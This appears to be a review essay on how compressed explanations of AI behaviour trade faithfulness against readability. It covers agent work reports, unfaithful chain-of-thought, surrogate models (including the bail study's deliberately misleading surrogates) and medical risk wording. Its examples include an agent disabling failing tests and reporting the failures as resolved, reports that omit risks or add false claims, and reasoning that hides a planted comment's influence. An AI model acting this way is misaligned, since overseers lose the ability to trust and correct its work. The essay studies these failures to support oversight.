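# Faithfulness and Comprehensibility in Compressed Explanations of AI Models for Overseers

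## Faithfulness, comprehensibility and what an overseer reads

A compressed explanation of an AI system is an account of its behaviour that is shorter or simpler than the process behind that behaviour. Most accounts that people read are compressed. A bank gives a rejected applicant a few reasons instead of the full scoring model, which has hundreds of inputs. A software agent, meaning a language model that runs commands and edits files on its own, ends a long job with a short message about what it did. Research on such accounts is spread across several fields that have developed largely separately: explainable AI, which develops ways to make models understandable to people; the study of how doctors and patients talk about risk; the law on giving reasons; and recent work on language models that write out their reasoning. In all of these fields, shortening an account makes it usable but can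 also remove the detail that would have exposed an error.

Suppose a company asks an agent to rewrite the part of its billing system that calculates invoices. The agent works for five hours, reading and editing files, running tests and reversing some of its own changes, and the software around it logs several thousand lines. The engineering manager who has to approve the work reads a ten-sentence report. This degree of compression is ordinary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents and found that the agent's closing report referred to about one action in eleven. The manager can still do the job well if the report includes what the manager needs to know, but nobody can tell from the report alone whether it does.

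### Terms

The manager is an overseer, meaning a person or AI monitor who reads an account of a model's behaviour to approve, correct or stop it. The full record is the most complete account available of what the model did. For the billing agent, this is the action log and the chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before it answers or acts. A summary is any shorter account that a person or program draws from the full record, or from the model itself, for an overseer to read.

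Faithfulness is how accurately an account reflects what produced the model's behaviour. Comprehensibility is how well the intended reader can understand and use the account in the time available, so an engineer may understand a page that is useless to a customer. Researchers usually measure an explanation's size, which is a cruder measure. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define an explanation's complexity by the mental effort it requires, but acknowledge that the formulas in use measure some form of size.

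Faithfulness has two components. Soundness is the degree to which an explanation's statements are true of the model, and completeness is the degree to which the explanation covers everything that influenced the model. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". One can be high while the other is low. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) proposes measuring completeness as the fraction of all cases that an explanation applies to. By that measure, the sentence "euro invoices round to the nearest cent" may be fully sound but only 40% complete if it applies to two in five invoices.

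Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too much, too little, or just right?*, varied soundness and completeness separately in explanations of a recommender system. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that explanations that were both sound and complete gave participants the most accurate picture of the system, but less benefit for the effort they required. The advice from this line of work was to be sound, be complete, and not overwhelm the reader, but it is often impossible to do all three at once.

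### Two gaps

The full record captures part of the model's computation that caused the billing agent to write its code, and the ten sentences capture part of that record. Information can be lost at either step, and the two losses need largely different remedies.

The gap between cause and record is narrow for an agent's actions and wider for its reasons. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that the surrounding software records each action as it happens, and the agent does not compose the log. The readable evidence of the agent's reasons, however, is text that the model itself wrote. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as information travelling from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, information also travels directly from the prompt to the answer, bypassing the text. The usual test plants a misleading hint in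 the prompt and checks whether the answer shifts to follow it without the chain of thought revealing the hint's influence.

The problem also appears without artificial, planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", and its own experiments found cases where the chain of thought omitted important parts of the decision. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when a model internally settled on an answer with when its text reached that answer, across nine open-weight models and seven reasoning benchmarks. The two often didn't coincide, and in the most common mismatch, the model had already settled on an answer but kept writing. These models were fairly small, and the method detects when an answer forms, not everything the model represents about it.

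However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. A model probably needs working notes for a five-hour rewrite of a billing system, but probably not for a small choice within it, such as which way to round.

Suppose a former employee had left a comment in one of the files recommending that the system round each line of an invoice separately. The agent follows the recommendation because of the comment, but its chain of thought justifies the choice by accounting convention and never mentions the comment. The report to the manager then reads "I round each line separately, following accounting convention." This summarises the chain of thought accurately but still misleads the manager, who has no reason to ask whether the comment was out of date, and better summarising would not fix the problem.

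*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates faithfulness from validity because a chain of thought can reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong. If the agent relied on an obsolete tax rule and wrote that down, the record is faithful but the invoices are wrong. That is a fairly good situation for an overseer because the error is visible in the record.

### What AI providers show in place of raw reasoning

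Many users cannot inspect the raw chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, describes settings that give developers a summary of the reasoning, short progress updates (a feature in beta) or an empty field, which is the default on the newer models. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it, so it cannot correct a misreading. The response also includes the complete reasoning in encrypted form, which the developer cannot read but the developer's software passes back on the next turn.

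According to its documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI likewise does not expose raw reasoning and returns a summary only to developers who request one. Google's guide to the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series describes "thought summaries" that developers can turn on with a setting. The practice is fairly recent. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. OpenAI's gpt-oss models may be an exception, since a developer in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on the company's forum, remarks that they give full access to their reasoning.

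The most complete account the manager has of the agent's reasons may therefore already be a summary, written by an author the manager did not choose. This does not affect the log of actions.

### Why shortening costs something, and when it does not

Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, give the basic argument for a tradeoff between faithfulness and comprehensibility. A complete and accurate trace of a prediction by a neural network with millions of nodes would be far too complex for anyone to understand, yet "*any* simplification sacrifices faithfulness". Any readable account therefore leaves out some details, and it is hard to decide which ones to omit.

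Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turned this into mathematics. Treat the model as a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function $g$ that imitates it. Let $K(f)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $f$ on every input. If readers can cope only with explanations of complexity $k$ or less, the smallest error that any explanation can achieve is

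$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \min_{K(g)\le k} \mathcal{E}(f,g),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures the disagreement between the two functions. Take the worst disagreement on any input. If it were zero for some $g$ simpler than $K(f)$, then $g$ and $f$ would be the same function and would have the same complexity, which is a contradiction. So every explanation below $K(f)$ errs somewhere. At $K(f)$ the error can be zero, and extra length beyond that point adds nothing to accuracy.

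The result therefore also implies that an explanation can be cut down to the shortest exact description without losing accuracy, because the cuts remove only redundancy. If the billing log contains the same test output forty times, one copy and the number forty preserve everything. Cutting further makes the explanation less accurate somewhere, and how much this matters depends on how error is measured. An account of the rounding rule that fails on one invoice in a thousand has a tiny average error, but its worst-case error is as large as possible, and a manager looking for the faulty invoice cares about the worst case.

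The theorem describes the general shape of the tradeoff, but not where it begins for a particular model. No general method can compute $K(f)$, so nobody can inspect a model and determine how much its explanation can be shortened without losing faithfulness. The theorem also concerns a model's behaviour on all inputs, whereas the manager wants an account of one job. Rao shows that explanations confined to a limited region of inputs can be much simpler.

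A more serious objection is that complexity in bits is a poor measure of what people find hard. The shortest exact description tends to be dense and unreadable, like a compressed file, and an account can become easier without becoming shorter. *Atlas* (2026) describes researchers who built matrices and dependency graphs from agents' logs because chronological order did not suit their questions. Rearranging the billing log by file or by failed test would help the manager without losing any information. Faithfulness and comprehensibility conflict when the reader still cannot take in an account that is well arranged and free of repetition. A large neural network is well past that point, so any readable account of it, including the simpler models that researchers fit to imitate it, must sacrifice some faithfulness.

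### Omission, distortion and false addition

A summary can fail its reader by leaving out something in the record. The billing agent disabled the refund tests because they kept failing, and the report does not mention refunds. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in the web framework Django. The coding agent had identified a risk that, with certain custom user models, changing a password and then accessing the site from another device would cause a server error instead of an ordinary logout. Its progress reports did not convey the condition.

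A report can mention an event but omit details a reader needs to understand it. In another of their cases, the report mentioned a test with a fake database program but not the two scripts involved or what each was for, and a reader could not answer a question about them.

Distortion misstates something in the record, such as reporting "all tests pass" when 200 of 212 passed. False addition introduces something the record does not support, such as "I checked the totals against last month's invoices" when no such check took place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) draws a similar distinction between claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that are broader or more certain than the records support. It adds that an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Even so, an overseer should not rely on it.

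Their opening example shows how a false claim can be added to a report of real work. A user reported missing database tables, and the agent added code to create them and said this ensured the tables would exist. But the code discarded every block of database commands because each began with a comment, and the user got the same errors after restarting the server.

Omission lowers completeness, while distortion and false addition lower soundness, but the distinction isn't sharp because an omission can also mislead. For example, "I ran the tests and resolved the failures" might pass as literally true of an agent that resolved them by switching the tests off. An overseer who checks each sentence against the log could accept it and come away with a false belief.

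Limited space forces omissions but rarely false statements, since "most tests pass" is as short as "all tests pass". The tradeoff between faithfulness and comprehensibility is therefore a much weaker excuse for false statements than it may seem. Omissions are also harder to check for than false claims, which at least give the overseer something to look up. A supervisor "cannot investigate a failure they were never told occurred", as Xu and colleagues put it.

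### Who is reading

Weld and Bansal hold that the best explanation depends on the audience, and contrast a house buyer whose mortgage application failed with a developer debugging the system. An affected person, such as the customer who receives a wrong invoice from the new billing code, needs a short explanation in which every item is true and usable. Subhash and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant, for whom listing a factor that would not change the decision is a serious fault. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions may prefer an explanation that includes some false leads to one that omits real ones, because an expert can rule out false leads but cannot recover a lead the explanation omitted.

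The people affected by an agent's actions often get the least information about them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found several systems that kept detailed technical traces but had no equivalent record for the person whose work, account or transaction had changed. A tool history may show that a message was sent but not who authorised the recipient or who can retract it. Keeping and sharing full logs is a poor remedy because it exposes credentials and private records to people who do not need them.

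The manager belongs to a different group, the users who supervise an agent or act on a model's advice. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, argue that practitioners need to know why a recommendation makes sense in their own field, while those who validate or audit a model need algorithmic detail. Their example is a medication adjustment presented with the scores age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08 and kidney function +0.15. Their fieldwork involved only six nursing staff and six AI experts, but the need is easy to believe. However, a good medical reason for a recommendation may not be the reason the model produced it, so an explanation can completely satisfy a nurse without being faithful to the model. Meske and colleagues also ask how to keep such explanations faithful.

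An auditor comes later, with more time and a narrower question, and needs the intact record more than a good summary. *A²E* (2026) describes a suitable format, which records each operation's start time, end time and status, and links it to the operation that led to it. An auditor of the billing system could use such a record to find when the refund tests were turned off and what happened just before, which the final report could not show.

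An AI monitor can read the whole log without a lapse in attention, and its main constraint is what it receives. Xu and colleagues had the same language model answer the same questions about an agent's work, once from the agent's reports and once from the full context. It did much worse from the reports, and fatigue or haste cannot explain the difference. Running a monitor over every line costs money, which is still a reason to shorten what it reads, but comprehensibility is a much weaker reason than it is for the manager.

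## Replacing a complex model with a simpler one

When a model is too complex to read, as a bank's loan model often is, one long-standing approach is to keep it and fit a second, much simpler model that imitates it. People read this simpler model, called a surrogate model, as an explanation of the complex one. Its faithfulness is unusually easy to test, at least in part, because anyone who can run both models on the same inputs can count how often they agree, which isn't possible with a prose explanation.

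### Building a surrogate

Suppose the bank wants a one-page description of how its model approves and rejects applicants. It runs the model on a sample of inputs, such as 10,000 past applications, and records the decisions. A program then searches for a set of if-then rules that gives the same decisions, with a penalty on length to keep the rules to a page. Whether the applicants later repaid their loans doesn't matter, because the surrogate should reproduce the model's decisions, including its mistakes.

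MUSE, a system that Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) present in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, produces rules at two levels. An outer condition picks out a group, such as applicants under 25, and the rules inside it describe how the model treats that group. Leaving out constants, the program looks for the rule set $R$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{cover}(R)-\lambda_2\,\mathrm{disagreement}(R)-\lambda_3\,\mathrm{conditions}(R)-\lambda_4\,\mathrm{ruleoverlap}(R)-\lambda_5\,\mathrm{featureoverlap}(R).$$

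Cover is the number of sampled cases that at least one rule applies to, and disagreement is the number where a rule gives a different answer from the model. Conditions is the total number of conditions in the rules. Rule overlap counts how often several rules apply to the same case, which leaves the reader unsure which one to follow. Feature overlap counts the features that appear both in an outer condition and in the rules inside it. The weights $\lambda$ control the trade-off between agreement with the model and the brevity and clarity of the rules. Fixed limits also apply, which in the experiments were 20 rules, five outer groups and seven conditions per clause.

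Fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate and the model agree. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, write it as

$$\text{fidelity} = 1-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(E(x),B(x))\big],$$

where $B$ is the complex model, $E$ is the explanation, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 when the two give different answers for input $x$ and 0 when they agree. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the loss over the kinds of input found in the data.

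For a neural network that diagnosed depression, MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80% with an average of ten conditions per rule, while competing methods needed at least twenty. People who read its rules answered 94.5% of questions about the network's behaviour correctly, but the researchers marked the answers against the rules, not the network. A reader could get full marks and still be wrong about the network wherever it departs from the rules, so the score measures only comprehensibility.

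### Explaining one decision

A customer whose application has just failed doesn't need rules for the whole population. Local methods fit a surrogate around a single case, and a widely used one is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME creates many altered copies of the application, perhaps with a lower income or a longer job history, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, typically a weighted sum of the features, and gives more influence to the copies closest to the original. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) gives the formula as

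$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\; L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),$$

where $f$ is the complex model and $g$ a candidate explanation. $L$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ in the neighbourhood of $x$, which $\pi_x$ defines, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, place LIME among 26 methods that simulate the removal of features and summarise what changes.

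Rao's result that explanations of a limited region can be much simpler supports this approach. But a LIME explanation doesn't show where its region ends. Lakkaraju and colleagues had planned to test people's comprehension of LIME's output, but early test subjects found the questions almost impossible to answer without knowing the region's limits.

The explanation also depends on how the software makes the altered copies. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, explained a model's predictions for 250 people in a US census dataset, once with LIME's own sampling and once by resampling the records of similar real people. The feature with the largest weight differed between the two methods in 90% of cases, whereas drawing a second sample of real records changed it in only 8%. LIME's copies were also often implausible. An anomaly detector flagged 36% of them, compared with 10%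 of held-out real records. The two methods differ in several ways, so Burger doesn't attribute the change in the top feature to any single difference.

### Where the disagreements fall

Suppose the bank's one-page surrogate agrees with the loan model on 9,900 of the 10,000 applicants, a fidelity of 99%. Suppose also that the model has learned a faulty rule that rejects anyone who changed their surname in the past year. Eighty of the applicants did so, and all of them would otherwise have got the loan. The surrogate has no rule about surnames, so it predicts approval for all 80. These applicants account for most of the 100 disagreements, and the surrogate's fidelity for them is zero.

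These numbers are invented, but there is a reason to expect something like them. A rule that covers 80 people takes up as much space as one that covers 3,000 but corrects far fewer answers, so a length penalty makes it among the first to be removed. If the 100 disagreements fell at random instead, they would include only about one of the 80 applicants. In the MUSE experiments, the program considered only conditions that held for at least 1% of the data, which would have excluded a condition true of 80 people in 10,000.

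Overall error is an average, weighted by the size of each group. Burger writes it as

$$D=\sum_k \mu(A_k)\,D_k,$$

where $\mu(A_k)$ is the share of cases in group $k$ and $D_k$ is the error within that group. For the loan model, the 80 applicants contribute $0.008 \times 1$ and everyone else contributes $0.992 \times 0.002$, which adds up to 1%. As with the one faulty invoice in a thousand, the average hides the worst case.

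Burger found a milder version of this in an experiment with local surrogates of a small neural network. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.109 near the case being explained but 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, because only 4% of the test points were near the case. Burger had chosen cases where the network was almost undecided, which are probably harder than most for a simple model to match. These cases are like borderline loan applicants, for whom a small error in the explanation matters a great deal.

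Reporting fidelity separately for different groups helps if somebody knows which groups to look at. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists fidelity measures calculated for each class of answer or within a neighbourhood. A figure for each class would not reveal much here. If the model rejected 3,000 people, the 80 would lower the surrogate's fidelity among them by less than three percentage points. The bank would do better to list the 100 disagreements and have someone read the files, since a reader would probably notice that most of these people had changed their surname. But this check would miss cases where the surrogate and the model give the same answer for different reasons.

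### The bail study

Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that a surrogate can match a model on every case in the data and still mislead readers. Let $x_1$ be a feature that readers consider legitimate and $x_2$ one that they think a model should never use, and suppose that the two are always equal in the data. The model outputs "yes" when $x_2 \ge 0$, and the surrogate outputs "yes" when $x_1 \ge 0$. The surrogate has perfect fidelity on the data, but it suggests that the model relies on $x_1$ when the model actually relies only on $x_2$.

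Real features are rarely identical, and a second theorem covers the approximate case. If a model without the prohibited features can nearly reproduce the original model's answers, and a readable explanation can describe this cleaner model well, then the explanation will also have high fidelity to the original model and will hide the prohibited features. This is possible because features are correlated. For instance, a model without access to race may be able to reconstruct much of that information from a person's postcode.

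Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, to test whether such explanations mislead people who know the field. The study used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail by US state courts between 1990 and 2009, with 37 features for each defendant. The students first said which features a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether someone would flee or reoffend. Their top choices to exclude were race and gender, and their top choices to include were earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

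The researchers then built a model that these students ought to reject. It used race and gender, ignored the two features the students wanted, and predicted outcomes with 83% accuracy. The model was a set of readable rules, so the researchers could show the model itself to some participants and measure how much they trusted it. They then fitted three surrogates to the model, using a modified version of MUSE that could ban some features and reward others.

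In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one surrogate, along with its fidelity. The researchers warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, then asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
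| The model itself | Shown | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | Absent | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report a 9.8-fold rise in trust from the model itself to surrogate 3. That surrogate left out race and gender, but it also added the two features that the students wanted, so the omission can't account for the whole rise. Comparing surrogates 2 and 3 isolates the effect of the omission better, because both include the wanted features. Trust was 10% when race and gender were shown and 88% when they weren't. Surrogate 1, which left out race and gender and added neither of the wanted features, still raised trust from 9.1% to 70%. Each percentage is based on only about ten people, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, and the participants' written reasons also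 centred on race and gender.

The fidelity figures would not have warned anyone. The surrogate that disclosed race and gender scored 98.9%, and the most misleading one scored 98.2%.

Six other students could explore the model through MUSE by asking for explanations organised around features they chose, and only one of them trusted the model. Six is a very small group, but the result makes sense, because a reader who can ask how the model treats defendants of different races doesn't need the surrogate to include race by default. Another check is to run the model on invented cases. In the proof, the model and its explanation agree only because $x_1$ and $x_2$ move together, so an input where the two differ would expose the mismatch. An overseer with access to the bail model could change a defendant's race, keep everything else fixed and see whether the answer changes. But breaking correlations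 this way can produce cases that would never occur, like many of LIME's altered copies.

These surrogates were designed to mislead people, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary ones do. Ordinary surrogates can still mislead, because a fitting program that rewards only agreement and brevity may select a feature that predicts the model's answers as well as the one the model uses. The bail surrogate left out a feature that the model used, but a surrogate can also add one that the model doesn't use. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this may have happened with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not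 depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

### Same answers, different reasons

More recent work shows that surrogates can match a model's answers without matching its reasons, even when no one is trying to mislead. When Burger shuffled the features in a sample of real records before fitting, the most important feature changed in 16% to 20% of explanations, about twice as often as with a fresh sample, while the surrogates' agreement with the model hardly changed. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports linear surrogates that closely matched a neural network's outputs but predicted real outcomes less well than the network did. Some did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. A surrogate can therefore match most of a network's behaviour but lose the predictive accuracy that justified using the network.

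Researchers who can't inspect a closed language model sometimes study an open one instead and hope the findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on yes/no questions about short passages. They compared how strongly each pair of models favoured "yes" or "no", then deleted one sentence at a time and compared how far each deletion shifted the answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the median was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. The median for the effects fell to 0.17 when they deleted single words instead.

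Part of this gap arises because all the models could distinguish most "yes" questions from "no" questions. Among questions with the same correct answer, agreement on sentences was about as high as agreement on answers. An open model was also a much better guide when its own answer depended heavily on one sentence. In the third of cases where this dependence was strongest, Qwen 2.5-14B identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. These models were not fitted to imitate one another, so they are surrogates in a looser sense than a MUSE rule set. The method also requires access to the probabilities behind a model's answers, which ruled out the Claude and GPT-5 families.

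### How fidelity changes with readability

*UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measures how an explanation's accuracy changes as it becomes easier to read. It uses 16 or 32 weighted concepts, such as "bed" and "pillow", to explain the answers of a neural network that recognises scenes in photographs. A concept can take any numerical value in the version that is hardest to read, and is either present or absent in the easiest. The paper measures the distance between the explanation's probabilities and the network's, where zero means that they are identical.

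Moving from the hardest version to the easiest increased this distance from 0.93 to 4.20 when the network had to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, from 1.26 to 2.95 for sixteen broad categories of scene, and from 2.20 to 4.12 for specific scenes such as bedrooms. The pattern didn't hold on the indoor/outdoor task when the researchers fitted explanations to match only the network's top answer. There, the present-or-absent version came closer, at 7.13 against 15.08. That result is difficult to interpret because the distance covers all the probabilities, and this kind of fitting ignored most of them.

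Changing the settings changed the reasons as well as the accuracy. Two explanations of the same scene typically shared only one or two of their ten most important concepts. For bedrooms, one easy-to-read explanation gave most weight to beds, pillows and the absence of buildings, while another that was just as easy to read gave most weight to caps, buffets and saucepans. So two people who ask for a simple explanation of the same network can get unrelated accounts of it, depending on what the designer chose to match.

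### Using an interpretable model instead

Rudin concludes that, for high-stakes decisions, people should use models simple enough to read instead of explaining complex ones. "Explanations must be wrong", Rudin writes, for a reason close to Rao's: a completely faithful explanation would be the original model. If a surrogate disagrees with the model 10% of the time and a reader can't tell when, the reader has reason to doubt it in every case. An interpretable model avoids this problem because the rules people read are the ones used to make the decision. If the bank had used a rule list from the start, any surname rule would have been visible in it.

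Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are less accurate on structured data with meaningful features, which describes most loan and bail records. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, yet a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts reoffending equally well. More inputs also create more chances for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But being able to read the models helped the team find and correct problems in the data, which improved performance significantly.

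Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. They point out that people rely on human experts, whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments. They also cite studies in which approximate explanations helped people predict a model's outputs and made doctors working with AI more accurate. This is a fair answer to the claim that such explanations are worthless, but it doesn't help an overseer who needs to know whether a model uses race.

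Their more serious point is that transparent models can struggle to match the performance of complex ones. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but maintains that designers can build some interpretability into vision models too. As of 2018, Rudin had not encountered a high-stakes application that required a complete black box. That argument is still strong for models that score loan applicants and defendants, but much weaker for language models, since no list of rules could do a task like rewriting a billing system.

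One alternative is to make part of a large model readable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. They compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and inserted a layer just before the model's output that lets them calculate exactly how much each concept contributes to a given word. The model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In their tests, the penalty for adding the concepts was small and did not grow with model size. However, some of each prediction still bypasses the named concepts, and an exact breakdown across thousands of them is far too long for most overseers, so somebody has to shorten it and may leave out something important.

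*Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) takes the features a neural network has learned and uses a classic, transparent method to make decisions from them. One such method finds the most similar past cases and chooses their majority outcome. Accuracy was largely comparable to the original network's, and the cases used are a faithful explanation of the decision, although they don't show why the network's features make those cases look similar. If the system uses 50 cases, showing all of them is faithful but tedious to read, while the nearest five are easy to read but may mostly have had the opposite outcome to the decision. Using only five cases to make the decision keeps the explanation short and complete, but may make decisions less accurate.

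## Replacing numbers with words in medical risk communication

Medicine has the longest experimental record on simplifying technical information for people who must act on it, with experiments dating back to the 1960s. Its researchers have an advantage over those who study explanations of neural networks because they usually know the true figure, such as the share of patients who get a side effect. They can therefore ask readers what they understood from a leaflet and measure how wrong the readers' answers are.

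### Words for numbers

European Commission guidance from 1998 ties the words used for side effects on drug leaflets to fixed frequency ranges. A "common" side effect affects between 1% and 10% of patients, and a "rare" one affects between 0.01% and 0.1%. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten randomised trials in which people read the same leaflet with either these words or numbers. Those who read the words estimated the risk to be much higher, by an average of 35 percentage points for common side effects.

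*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies that asked people to assign numbers to such words or say which format they preferred. The table compares the official meanings with the review's pooled results. The last column gives the gap Büchter and colleagues found between readers of words and readers of numbers.

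| Word | Official meaning | Average reading | Lowest and highest individual readings | Gap between words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 5% to 100% | 32 points |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 59% | 10% to 100% | 35 points |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 18% | 0% to 90% | 11 points |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% | 0% to 80% | 10 points |

The average readings of "common" and "very common" were almost the same, although the official ranges don't overlap. Individual readings varied so much that, according to Andreadis and colleagues, patients won't necessarily think a "common" problem is more likely than a "rare" one. In two large studies with a total of 1,053 participants, about 70% gave a figure outside the official range.

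Part of this error comes from the Commission's definitions, since few people would call something that happens to one person in fifty "common". But better definitions would only help a little. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in which patients put "almost never" at 9.9% and "rarely" at 7.5%, so there may be no everyday word for a risk of 1 in 10,000. New definitions also wouldn't make readers agree on what each word means. Andreadis and colleagues cite a finding that polite speakers conveyed lower risks than less polite ones, so the choice of word depends partly on the speaker.

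These misreadings affected what people said they would do. On a six-point scale, readers who saw numbers rated themselves 0.9 points more likely to take a drug with common side effects, and 0.4 points more likely when the side effects were rare. But nearly all the trials used imaginary prescriptions, and all ten came from two UK research groups.

Vromans, Pauws and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, ran a similar experiment with 141 Dutch people who had been through cancer. Each participant read descriptions of four possible side effects of chemotherapy. Half saw only words, and half saw words followed by numbers. People who read that a side effect was "common" put their own risk at 67.5% on average, compared with 33.6% for those who read "common, 10 out of 100". For "very common", the average was 74.9% with the word alone and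 53.7% with "40 out of 100" added. With the other factors in the experiment set aside, the format accounted for 36% of the variation in people's estimates, a very large effect.

Words also made the two risks seem closer than they were. The true figures were 30 points apart, but people who saw numbers estimated a gap of 20 points, and people who saw only words estimated 7. A patient comparing two treatments on words alone could easily miss that one is four times as likely to cause a problem.

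Half of the descriptions referred to people "like you", meaning people of the reader's sex and age group. When the risk was described only in words, this phrasing raised people's estimates by five to eight points and made them feel less uncertain about the risk, although the stated likelihood was the same. Neither effect appeared when the descriptions also included numbers.

Even so, people who had just read "10 out of 100" answered 34% on average. The question asked about their own chances, and about two-thirds of them had already experienced fatigue as a side effect, so some may have had good reason to answer higher. The Dutch word shown with the number, *vaak*, may also have raised their estimates. It can also mean "often", and Büchter and colleagues found slight evidence in one trial that putting a word beside a number weakens the number's effect. Vromans and colleagues had no group that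 saw only numbers, so their experiment can't show whether the word made a difference.

Some patients misunderstand numbers too. *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients* (Carey, Herrmann and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 210 Australian cancer patients. About 65% knew that "1 in 5" means 20%, but 22% thought it meant 5%. Between 28% and 30% wanted their doctor to use words alone, while 38% to 43% wanted both words and numbers. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, most people preferred numbers, alone or with words. Doctors often don't provide numbers. In one survey, family doctors used numbers or charts in only 27% of the visits in which they described a patient's risk of heart disease.

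### Relative risk without the baseline

A number can also mislead if the reader doesn't know what it is a proportion of. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 people have a stroke without a drug and 1 in 1,000 have one with it. Writing $p_0$ for the risk without the drug and $p_1$ for the risk with it,

$$\text{relative reduction}=\frac{p_0-p_1}{p_0}=50\%,\qquad \text{absolute reduction}=p_0-p_1=0.1\ \text{percentage points}.$$

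If a drug lowers the risk of stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, a leaflet can truthfully use the phrase "50% lower risk of stroke". On average, 1,000 people would have to take the drug to prevent one stroke. If the risk fell from 20 in 100 to 10 in 100, the leaflet could use the same phrase, but only ten people would have to take the drug for each stroke prevented. The phrase is accurate in both cases, but it omits the baseline risk, $p_0$, which a reader needs to work out the absolute benefit.

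*The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes an advertisement claiming that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, cuts the risk of stroke "by nearly half". The risk over four years was 2.8% without the drug and 1.5% with it, so about 77 people would need to take it for four years to prevent one stroke. The paper cites several studies in which such claims led doctors as well as patients to overestimate a drug's benefit, so medical training doesn't reliably prevent this mistake.

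The same omission can exaggerate a harm. In 1995, media reports and letters to British doctors warned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. Büchter and colleagues put the absolute increase at 0.014%, or about one extra case for every 7,000 women. Many women stopped taking the pill, and many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed.

### When fewer facts help

Leaving facts out can improve decisions. *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2007) reports three experiments in which 303 working-age adults chose between hospitals. In the first, people who received less information understood cost and quality better and were more likely to choose a higher-quality hospital. In the other two, more people chose well when the presentation made the most important measure easier to evaluate, and when higher numbers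 always meant better performance. The benefits were especially strong for people less comfortable with numbers.

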